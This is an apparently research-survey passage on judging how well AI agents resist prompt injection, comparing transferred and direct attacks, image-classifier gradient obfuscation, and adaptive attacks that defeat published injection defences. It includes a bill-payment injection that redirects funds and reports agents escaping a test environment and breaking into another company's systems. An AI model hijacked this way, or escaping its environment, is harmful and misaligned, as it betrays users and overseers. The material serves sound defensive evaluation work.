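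The analogy with ciphers is imperfect because users of a cipher can quickly replace a stolen key, while a developer whose weights leak would have to train a new model. This makes relying on secrecy riskier for models than for ciphers. It also makes Kerckhoffs's standard very hard to meet. Every current model may fail it, in which case it would be little help in choosing between them.

On the opposing view, a company should judge its service by how well it resists the attackers it actually faces, most of whom don't have the model's weights. Secrecy and query limits count as real protection because they make attacks harder for these people.

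Keeping the defence secret stopped some attacks in a test by Nasr and colleagues, but most still succeeded. They attacked MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a different, hidden request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the call as the result of an injection. An automated search given no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time against an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B. When the search was given full information about the defence, it succeeded 95% of the time.

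How much a query limit helps depends on where attackers test their injections. One of Shi and colleagues' methods needed 2,160 queries to find its best injection against Gemini 2.5, which would take about three weeks on one account limited to 100 queries a day. The attacker can run all these queries on their own account with an invented mailbox, so the victim's agent receives only the finished injection. Shi and colleagues focus on injections that work in conversations the attacker has never seen, because one such injection can target many users. A query limit helps against this attacker only if it makes testing too slow or too expensive, or if the company notices the testing.

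Kerckhoffs's principle is about how vulnerable a model is to someone who knows everything about it, while the case for secrecy is about how vulnerable a deployed service, with its filters and limits, is to the people who can reach it now. The two views can therefore both be right about the same product. Shi and colleagues address the model's vulnerability more than the service's, since they left out the safeguards around the public version of Gemini and deliberately assumed no query limits or monitoring.

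A failed transfer doesn't show whether a model can resist an attacker who has its weights. It also doesn't show whether the model can resist the usual attacker on a public service, because anyone with an account can query the model and so has at least level 1 access. Attackers are realistically limited to level 0 only when they can't use the model at all, for example if a company has trained it for internal use, or when they don't know which model they are attacking.

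### Google DeepMind's attacks on Gemini

Developers have the weights of their own models, so they could run attacks at every level, but Shi and colleagues tested Gemini only at levels 1 and 2. They tried the gradient-based method GCG in early tests but dropped it because a search using only probabilities was more efficient at finding injections that worked across prompts.

In their tests, a user asks the agent to summarize an email or calendar event containing an injection, which is meant to make the agent pass on private information from earlier in the conversation. The attacker knows what type of information to look for, such as a passport number, but not the number itself. The table shows the success rate of the best injection each method found, on conversations the attacker had not used for practice. TAP and Actor-Critic use a language model to write and revise injections, while Beam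 Search adds random tokens and keeps those that help.

| Method | Level of access | Email: Gemini 2.0, then 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0, then 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 1 | 99.8%, 53.6% | 100%, 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 2 | 66.2%, 40.8% | 96.8%, 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 2 | 74.8%, 4.2% | 98.6%, 0% |

The method with the least access did best in every case, so how an attacker searches can matter more than what the attacker can see. This doesn't mean that extra access is a disadvantage, since an attacker who has probabilities could also run TAP.

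Google had trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections produced by these same methods. Before attacking it directly, the team tested it on 1,799 prompts containing injections optimized against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that without the direct attacks they "would have incorrectly concluded" that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

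The two tests are not strictly comparable, because the 18% is an average over many injections and five other tools, while the 94.6% is for the best injection in one scenario. A fairer comparison is how much each kind of attack weakened from one version to the next. The success rate of the transferred injections fell by about 80%. The success rate of the best direct attack fell by 46% in the email scenario, where the tool had appeared in the training data, and by 5% in the calendar scenario, where it had not. The training made Gemini harder to hijack, but by much less than the transfer test suggested.

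### Why gradients help less with text than with images

Gradients are much less useful for attacking language models than for attacking image classifiers because text is discrete. An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly in the direction given by the gradient, but can only change a token by replacing it with another one.

The model represents each token as a vector. Suppose that $L$ is the attacker's loss, which is low when the attack works, and that the token at some position has vector $e$. The gradient gives an estimate of what happens to the loss if the attacker replaces that token with one whose vector is $e'$:

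$$L_{\text{new}}\approx L+(e'-e)\cdot\nabla_{e}L.$$

The estimate is accurate when $e'$ is very close to $e$, as it is when an attacker changes a pixel's value slightly. But the vectors of different tokens can be far apart, with no valid tokens between them, and the estimate may then be badly wrong. Nasr and colleagues add that small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects on a model's behaviour.

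The attacker therefore has to use the gradient to pick promising replacements, then run the model on each to see which ones work. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token string has two million possible single-token replacements, and there are $10^{100}$ possible strings. With its usual settings, GCG runs the model 256,000 times to optimize one such string.

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues still considered gradient-based attacks on text unreliable and generally recommended methods that work on the text directly. They used gradients against only one of the 12 defences they tested, a defence against jailbreaks. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for an attack based on reinforcement learning. Hofer and colleagues' finding that random replacements did at least as well as GCG's gradients also suggests that gradients help little in attacks on text.

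Weights are still valuable to an attacker who never computes a gradient, because the attacker can query the model privately, without limits or monitoring, and see the probability of any output. Better gradient methods may also appear, and an attacker with the weights could use them on a model that had withstood every earlier attack. So the weakness of today's gradient attacks is a poor reason to assume that $V_3$ is close to $V_1$.

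### The case for white-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors should have white-box access even to systems that the public can use only as a black box, partly because many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones. An auditor who optimizes an attack on an open-weight model and hopes it transfers to the target is using a different model's gradients, when the developer could easily supply the target's own. They acknowledge that gradients are harder to use on text and that some black-box methods are competitive. But the two kinds of method find different weaknesses, since a person or a language model would be very unlikely to write the nonsense strings that gradient-based searches often produce.

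White-box access also lets an auditor attack the model's internal representations directly. Attacks of this kind rarely transfer between models, as Gupta and colleagues showed, but that is no obstacle when the auditor is testing the model they were made for. Let $r(a)$ be the representation that text $a$ produces, and $s(r)$ the probability that representation $r$ leads to a hijacking. Since texts can produce only some of the possible representations,

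$$\max_{a}\,s\big(r(a)\big)\le\max_{r}\,s(r).$$

If no representation within some range hijacks the model, then no text that produces a representation in that range can hijack it either. A failed transfer can't provide this kind of upper limit. In practice, the auditor's search may miss a harmful representation, and it may find one that no text can produce. The evidence that Casper and colleagues cite for a link between the two kinds of robustness comes mainly from image models.

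The main objection to white-box access is that it creates new risks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) agrees that white-box access allows the most accurate evaluations, but warns that activations and gradients could help an evaluator reconstruct parts of the model. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run their tests through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or work on the developer's premises under confidentiality agreements. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) suggests starting deeper-than-black-box evaluations with high-stakes uses or the most advanced models.

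For now, developers decide how much outsiders can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, though the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and two non-profit organizations have had deeper access in some tests. Even a serious incident may not change this. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three researchers who carried out the only outside investigation had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026).

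Other researchers question how much access an audit needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and points out that such access shows how the system behaves, whatever its internal design. Stronger access would then need a justification for each type of audit.

Goyal and colleagues tested this idea by training small detectors with varying amounts of access, data and computing power. One task was to tell a language model's lies from its honest replies. They measured success as the probability that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 example conversations but no access to the model's internal activations, the detectors scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 conversations and the activations of one layer, they scored 0.92, and further layers added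 almost nothing. More data could therefore make up for most of the missing access.

In another task, the detector had to spot when a developer had replaced a classifier's real answer with its answer to a different input. Detectors given only the answers did no better than chance, however much data or computing power they had. So whether an auditor needs access depends on the task.

It is unclear which of these patterns would hold for agent hijacking. All three of Goyal and colleagues' tasks measure how well an auditor does on typical cases, whereas an attacker looks for a single input on which the model fails. The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lies, more access lowered the score. An auditor who fits a test too closely to known attacks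 could have the same problem, even with access to the weights.

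## Gradient obfuscation in image classifiers

Developers of closed models withhold the gradients from outsiders. In 2017 and 2018, researchers found image classifiers whose gradients were useless even to people who had the weights. The designers had attacked these classifiers themselves, and when the attacks failed, they concluded that the classifiers were robust. Attacks transferred from other models helped to expose the mistake, which makes the episode a useful precedent for judging failed attacks on agents.

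### How a gradient attack works and how it can fail

An attacker with white-box access to a classifier $f$ starts from an image $x$, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, whose true label is $y$. The goal is a small change that makes the loss $L$ large, which means that the classifier gives the true label a low probability. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 values. A single gradient computation shows, for every one of them, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves each value by the full permitted amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

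$$x'=x+\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

Stronger, iterative attacks take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and pull back any value that has moved by more than $\epsilon$. A common limit is 0.031, about 8 of 256 brightness levels, a change that a person will hardly notice.

A defence can stop a gradient-based attack by correcting the classifier's errors, or just by making them harder to find. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) gives the example of a classifier changed to report only the most likely label instead of probabilities. A tiny change to a picture of an airplane now leaves the output at "airplane", so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to alter the image. But the classifier still mislabels every image it mislabelled before. An attacker can train another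 classifier that does have gradients, attack that one, and use the resulting images against the original.

This condition is called gradient masking, a term from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). The paper tested defensive distillation, which trains a classifier on another classifier's probabilities and so flattens its gradients near the training images. One-step attacks computed on the defended classifier mostly failed. The researchers then trained a substitute to imitate the defended classifier's labels. Attacks computed on the substitute transferred to the defended classifier at every setting of the defence.

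Nobody had designed defensive distillation to hide gradients. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) points out that training can produce gradient masking even when nobody intends it. This can happen because a classifier that defeats the attack used in training gets the same reward whether it has become more accurate or has only made adversarial examples harder to find.

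### Three ways to spoil a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They found three kinds and a way around each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step whose output jumps instead of changing smoothly. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become six ones followed by four zeros. The gradient through this step is zero almost everywhere.

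The remedy uses the fact that a network runs in two directions. The forward pass computes the output from the image, and the backward pass works back from the output to find the gradient. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass and puts a smooth stand-in for the jumping step on the backward pass. Many defences clean up the image with some function $g$ before classifying it, and the cleaned image is close to the original, so $g(x)\approx x$. The stand-in can then be the function that changes nothing, and the gradient at an image $\hat{x}$ is approximately

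$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but on average they lead in a harmful direction. Using the stand-in on the forward pass too worked far worse or not at all, because the attack was then aimed at a different classifier.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that add randomness, for instance by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. If $t$ is a random transformation from a set $T$, the attacker instead computes the gradient of the average output, which equals the average of the gradients:

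$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,f(t(x))=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x f(t(x))\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

Averaging gradients over $k=10$ random draws per step was enough to defeat one defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. The resizing defence's designers had written that an attack over a larger set of random choices would be "computationally impossible". Averaging reduced their classifier's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

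Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times. The gradient of the whole process is a product with one factor for each round, so after many rounds it can become too small or too large to use for choosing a step. After 100 rounds, for example, the product is about 0.00003 if every factor is 0.9, and almost 14,000 if every factor is 1.1.

Here the attacker can change variables. Suppose $g$ is the repeated process and a smooth function $h$ produces only images that $g$ leaves unchanged, so $g(h(z))=h(z)$. The attacker searches over $z$ instead of pixels. The defended classifier's output is then $f(g(h(z)))=f(h(z))$, so the attacker can compute the gradient without differentiating through $g$.

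### Nine defences from one conference

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. They selected the nine whose designers argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

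| Defence | Kind of obfuscation | Images | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | Small photographs | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as compression | Shattered, in part stochastic | ImageNet photographs | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Shattered | Small photographs | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | Small photographs | 0% |
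| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet photographs | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | Small photographs | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | Handwritten digits | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | Small photographs | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | Small photographs | 15% |

The accuracies cannot be compared across rows because the data and the limits on the attacker differ. Cascade adversarial training kept 15% accuracy against an attacker held to half the usual limit for small photographs, while ordinary adversarial training kept over 70% at the same limit.

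Several designers had reported much higher figures. In its designers' tests, PixelDefend, which rewrites an image into a more typical one before classifying it, had kept 46% accuracy under attack, and the best input transformations had kept over 60%. The designers' testing was reasonable by the standards of the time, and most had run their own attacks with full access to the weights.

Defense-GAN withstood attack partly because it works imprecisely. It uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image, and replaces each input with the closest image that the generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched over those numbers instead of pixels and found images that the generator could produce, that looked like the original, and that the classifier mislabelled. A perfect version of the defence would pass those images through unchanged, leaving the classifier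 with 0% accuracy. The actual version searches imprecisely and alters the images enough to undo the attack. A second attack, which used an approximation of the defence to compute gradients, succeeded 45% of the time.

The local intrinsic dimensionality detector was easier to beat. It failed to flag adversarial examples that the ordinary classifier mislabelled with high confidence, even when the attacker made them on that classifier without knowing that a detector existed. (Its designers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defence.)

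Adversarial training held up best among the defences for small photographs. It chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to do well on the worst permitted change to each training image:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The defense's 47% accuracy under attack is credible partly because the attacks clearly worked. They succeeded on the other 53% of images, and more often when they were allowed to change the images more. The result is also narrow, since training against changes measured in one way gives only limited protection against changes measured in another.

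### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

1. One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
2. Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
3. Attacks with no limit on how far they may change the image succeed less than 100% of the time.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
5. Raising the limit on the change does not raise the success rate.

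None of these could happen if the tester had found the best attack each time. As with the levels of access to an agent, if the tester appears to do better from a weaker position than from a stronger one, they missed a better attack from the stronger position.

The sign of gradient obfuscation that bears most directly on transfer is that black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% under an iterative white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples made on another adversarially trained classifier. The white-box attack therefore could not have been the strongest one possible. Using the smooth stand-in, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30%, lower than that of adversarial training without the encoding.

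The transferred attack therefore exposed the false robustness, but the measured accuracy was still more than twice the true figure. If the attack had failed, the designers would have had one less reason to doubt the 80%, which would have been just as wrong. Although a successful transferred attack shows that a classifier is vulnerable, a failed one could mean either that the classifier is robust or that both attacks were poor.

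*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* contains an early example of the second possibility. The researchers trained a digit classifier on one-step attacks with a limit of 0.3, then attacked it with a limit of 0.4. Attacks computed on a substitute model succeeded 10.3% of the time, compared with 29.6% for attacks computed on the classifier itself. When the training limit was only 0.15, the substitute's attacks did better, at 71.3% compared with 43.3%. A tester needs to run both kinds of attack, because which one succeeds more often depends on the defence.

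In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the five signs do not cover every case of obfuscation, so a defence that shows none of them may still be unsound. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network, and report that treating a defence as sound because it showed none of the signs had become a trend. Athalye and colleagues had themselves said that the signs might be incomplete. In the slides for a talk on their paper, they write that the purpose of an evaluation is "to FAIL to show the defense is WRONG", and warn that going through the motions is not enough.

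### Ensemble adversarial training

Athalye and colleagues left out one defence because its designers claimed only black-box security, which in this case meant resistance to transferred attacks.

Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on one-step attacks. It resisted those attacks, but iterative attacks still beat it. Since iterative attacks rarely transferred between classifiers, and the one-step attacks that did transfer failed against this one, the researchers mistakenly concluded that it was robust against outsiders, who would have to transfer attacks from another model.

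*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that this was wrong. The classifier mislabelled 22.0% of unaltered images. Its error rate was 26.6% under a direct one-step attack, but between 35.2% and 36.3% under one-step attacks transferred from four other classifiers. Training had made the loss curve sharply around each image, so the gradient there pointed in a poor direction for an attack. When the attacker took a small random step away from the image before computing the gradient, the classifier's error rate under direct attack rose to 64.8%. As with thermometer encoding, the transferred attack revealed the problem, and a better direct attack showed how large it was.

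Their solution was to train a classifier partly on adversarial examples from other, fixed classifiers. The classifier being trained doesn't affect those attacks, so it can't weaken them by distorting its own gradient. Tramèr and colleagues then tested it with 20 attacks transferred from classifiers not used in the training. Their most robust classifier mislabelled 20.2% of unaltered images and only 27.0% under the most effective of these attacks. It also came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with an average accuracy of 95.3% against the other teams' transferred attacks.

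Their theorem bounds the error under a future black-box attack only if that attack is not "much stronger", on average, than those used in training. Nobody could check this condition in advance, and later work found attacks that violated it.

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, found that ordinary classifiers tend to rely on similar regions of an image, while defended classifiers relied on other regions. They traced much of the defended classifiers' resistance to this difference. An attack tuned to one ordinary classifier, with the image in one exact position, therefore often failed against the defended ones. Dong and colleagues optimized each attack over many slightly shifted copies of the image, which made it depend less on the regions the source classifier relied on. Their best attack fooled eight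 defences 82% of the time on average, without querying any of them.

*Skip Connections Matter* (2020) went further by using skip connections, which many networks have and which carry information past a block of layers unchanged. Its method gives more weight to the part of the gradient that flows through these connections, because attacks built that way transfer better. The table shows how often several attacks fooled the most robust classifier from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* when each could change the image by the same maximum amount.

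| Attack method | Made on one source classifier | Made on three source classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard iterative attack | 7.0% | 23.5% |
| With more weight on skip connections | 20.0% | 51.2% |
| With shifted copies | 38.2% | 66.2% |
| With both | 44.0% | 77.8% |

The target was the same in every cell, and no attacker had access to it. Its apparent robustness fell from 93% to 22% because people became better at making attacks that transfer. The standard attack in the top row could fool its source model almost every time. A tester who had used only that attack would have seen it fail to transfer and greatly overestimated the target's robustness.

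Direct attacks had shown years earlier that these classifiers were still vulnerable. The original paper reported that iterative attacks and attacks with a random first step still beat the classifiers when computed on them directly, with error rates similar to those of Kurakin's classifier, around 60%. Tramèr and colleagues set this result aside because an outsider could use such attacks only if they transferred, which they rarely did at the time. That was a fair account of what outsiders could do in 2017, but by 2020 they could do more.

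In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues say that the defence still improves robustness to the newer attacks, though far less accuracy remains. Low transfer can also reflect real progress. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) argue that researchers have mostly tested black-box attacks on weak defences, and that the resulting conclusions about transfer do not hold for stronger ones. Transfer rates measured on one generation of defences are therefore a poor guide to the next and can err in either direction.

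### The 2019 checklist

The year after the ICLR study, Carlini and colleagues, including Athalye and several designers of defences, turned such lessons into a checklist. It includes transfer as one test among many and recommends that the source be as similar as possible to the defended classifier and trained on the same data. The undefended version of the same classifier is a good first source, and an adversarially trained classifier or a group of several sources may work better. The attacks should fool the source with high confidence. If they succeed on the target more often than white-box attacks do, the white-box attacks need improvement.

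Other items check whether the attack itself works. Testers should double the number of steps and confirm that the attack's success rate no longer rises. They should confirm that the attack succeeds with the defence switched off, and try any new attack on a defence already known to be broken. They should also report accuracy on unattacked images, because a classifier that does badly on these may be of no use.

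Carlini and colleagues ask for the classifier's worst result on each image across all attacks, instead of its result against the best single attack. Suppose that attack X fools a classifier on half of the images and attack Y fools it on the other half. Each succeeds on only 50% of images, but an attacker who picks the better one for each image can fool it on every image. The measure $V$ for agents likewise takes the best attack for each scenario.

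Carlini and colleagues warn that the items on their checklist are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass all of them, and some of the strongest defences of the time did not. They included each item because it would have caught a real error in a published evaluation, so the list covers only mistakes that had already been made.

### How far the analogy with agents goes

An optimizer can fail to find an attack that exists, whether the attack is an injection or an image. Goodfellow and Papernot's classifier, which hides its probabilities but still makes the same errors, resembles a closed model in this respect. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* tested the same idea on real services. The researchers trained digit classifiers on Amazon's and Google's platforms, then built a substitute for each using only the labels returned by 800 queries. Attacks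 developed on the substitutes fooled Amazon's classifier 96.2% of the time and Google's 88.9%.

Obfuscated classifiers differ from closed agents, however, because their gradients are unreliable even for their designers, whose own tests are therefore misleading. A closed agent may have good gradients, which its developer can compute at any time. The developer can therefore often use direct attacks to settle whether the agent is robust, while outsiders can only guess from transfer. The designers of the ICLR defences first had to notice that their direct attacks were broken.

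The image researchers' white-box attacks didn't work properly, so a transferred attack was sometimes the stronger test. With closed agents, a transferred injection is usually the weaker test, and the dispute is over what its failure means. The image precedent supports trusting only successful transfers, and ensemble adversarial training is a clear case against trusting failed ones.

Only some of the warning signs work for agents. When a black-box attack beats one that uses more information, as in Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini, that still shows the second attack searched poorly. But when random changes beat gradient-guided ones, as in Hofer and colleagues' experiments with GCG, that does not necessarily mean a defence is masking gradients, because gradients are a poor guide to replacing tokens even in an undefended model.

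The most important check for gradient obfuscation that can't be applied to injections is the attack with no limit on how much it changes the input. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace a cat with a dog, and a working classifier will then answer "dog". The attack must therefore succeed every time, and a success rate below 100% proves that it is faulty. Injections have no equivalent test, because the attacker can already write anything, and an agent that never took instructions from tool outputs would resist every possible text. A success rate of zero could therefore mean either a perfect agent or a useless attack, and there is no limit left to raise to find out which.

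Testers can still do part of this check by running the same attack on an agent known to be vulnerable, or on the same agent with its defence removed. Success there shows that the attack can work, but it may still have been poorly suited to the agent that resisted it, as the 7% in the table above illustrates.

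## Language-model defences before and after direct attack

Most of the obfuscated image classifiers lost their apparent robustness once someone designed an attack specifically for them. Researchers have since attacked language models and their defences in the same way, often testing a borrowed attack and a direct one on the same system. Comparing the results shows how well resistance to borrowed attacks predicts resistance to direct ones.

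### Twelve published defences

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr's team used four kinds of attacker: a gradient method, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, a search in which a language model rewrites the most promising attempts, and more than 500 people in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the team chose the methods that seemed most likely to work.

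Eight of the defences protect agents, and the researchers attacked these with both the search and human attackers. Spotlighting marks the text that tools return, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that look for injections. MELON, described earlier, runs the agent a second time with a different request. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore injections, so it has its own column in the table. Each cell gives the success rate of a fixed template from AgentDojo, then the share of 80 scenarios in which the search succeeded within 800 queries.

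| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30%, 100% | 0%, 75% | 35%, 100% | 5%, 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28%, 99% | 0%, 47% | 28%, 99% | 1%, 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21%, 95% | 0%, 69% | 25%, 100% | 4%, 99% |
| Protect AI | 15%, 90% | 0%, 81% | 31%, 94% | 6%, 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26%, 94% | 0%, 75% | 35%, 99% | 4%, 95% |
| Model Armor | 28%, 90% | 0%, 56% | 33%, 82% | 4%, 82% |
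| PIGuard | 0%, 71% | 0%, 49% | 1%, 61% | 0%, 64% |
| MELON | 0%, 89% | 0%, 71% | 23%, 95% | 0%, 84% |

Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting, while their search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% comes from combining Spotlighting with Meta SecAlign. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting barely reduced the static attack's success rate, from 30% to 28%. Meta SecAlign is a better example of a defence that scored well at first but failed against the search. Its designers reported an attack success rate of 2%, but the search succeeded 96% of the time.

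PIGuard held up best on three of the four models, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. Attacks on MELON succeeded 95% of the time on Llama when the attacker had full information about the defence, and 76% of the time otherwise. The other four defences, which address jailbreaks or models without tools, did no better. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded every time against two of them, StruQ and Circuit Breakers.

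Nasr and colleagues conclude that a small static test gives a false sense of security, and that a defence's designers should try as hard as they can to break it. For agents, their table doesn't support their claim that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two defences with a static attack success rate of zero were the two that the search broke least often, though MELON's rate was only a point below the next defence's.

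The attackers had ample computing power, and when they targeted filters, their search also received the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker would rarely see. The defences may therefore have some practical benefit that the success rates under direct attack don't show. The median successful search needed 14 queries against Llama and 37 against Meta SecAlign, so SecAlign's training did make attacks slower to find.

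### New attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The test that CAISI published in January 2025 makes the same comparison for a whole model. New attacks raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%, although the model was then one of the best at resisting the attacks supplied with AgentDojo. These figures compare the strongest old attack with the strongest new one.

The red teamers measured their attacks on held-out user tasks, so the result can't come from attacks that work only by referring to one particular request. The published account mentions holding back only user tasks, so the attacker's goals may have been the same in the held-out tasks as in the others. The attacks also succeeded in AgentDojo's other environments, which suggests that they exploited something general about the model.

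The test doesn't show that the static ranking was wrong, because CAISI reports no comparable effort to attack the lower-ranked models, which might have done even worse.

### People and automated attackers

In 2025 people were still stronger attackers than automated search. Nasr and colleagues compared the two on 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both had attacked. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and at least one human participant succeeded on every one.

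This comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario independently while the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search had a higher success rate than the other two.

The results for the defences look different when measured by success rate per submission. With MELON, the participants' rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard, the rate rose for five of the six models tested, including from 9.3% to 23.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A filter is unlikely to make a model easier to hijack, so the participants may have got better between challenges or reused text that had already worked.

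Automated attackers have since overtaken people on at least one set of scenarios. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models while those models trained to resist it. The training used about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. On scenarios from the Arena, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human participants when it wrote one attack without practice, and did better when it could query the target first. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either GPT-5.5 or the people.

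Even under direct attack, a model can look robust because the attacking model is too weak. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had teams of agents search for injections together and share notes on what worked. When the agents ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, they broke none of 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. When they ran on Gemini 4 Argon, they broke 13.

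### Later tests of added defences

Studies from 2026 mostly agree that static tests overstate how well added defences work, but they find wide differences between defences. *AutoDojo* compared AgentDojo's fixed template with injections that a language model revised over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback. The table gives the results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

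| Defence | How it works | Static | Revised | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off tool outputs | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| DataFilter | Removes suspected injections | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Protect AI | Removes suspected injections | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| PIGuard | Removes suspected injections | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
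| DRIFT | Checks actions against a plan | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | Limits which tools the agent may use | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | Checks where tool arguments come from | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Plans from the user's request alone and checks arguments | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

Some revised rates are lower than the static ones because *AutoDojo* didn't let its optimizer return the original template. The static test didn't distinguish PIGuard from CaMeL, since both had perfect scores, but the revised injections got past PIGuard 28% of the time and never got past CaMeL.

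In one case where PIGuard failed, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants the money to go to a different account. The static injection gives the agent explicit instructions, which PIGuard detects and deletes. The revised injection is written as part of the bill, with the attacker's account among the payment details. PIGuard deletes nothing, and the agent pays the attacker.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the same pattern on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Direct attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that did best on static tests, including PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign. The gap between static and direct results may be somewhat exaggerated, because the static rates cover 420 cases and the direct rates cover only 40, taken from a subset selected as vulnerable.

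Static tests can also rank two defences wrongly. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to resist injections, ACT and BCT. On OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better against static attacks. The researchers then trained a separate attacker against each version of the model. The attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT.

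### Whole models under fixed and revised injections

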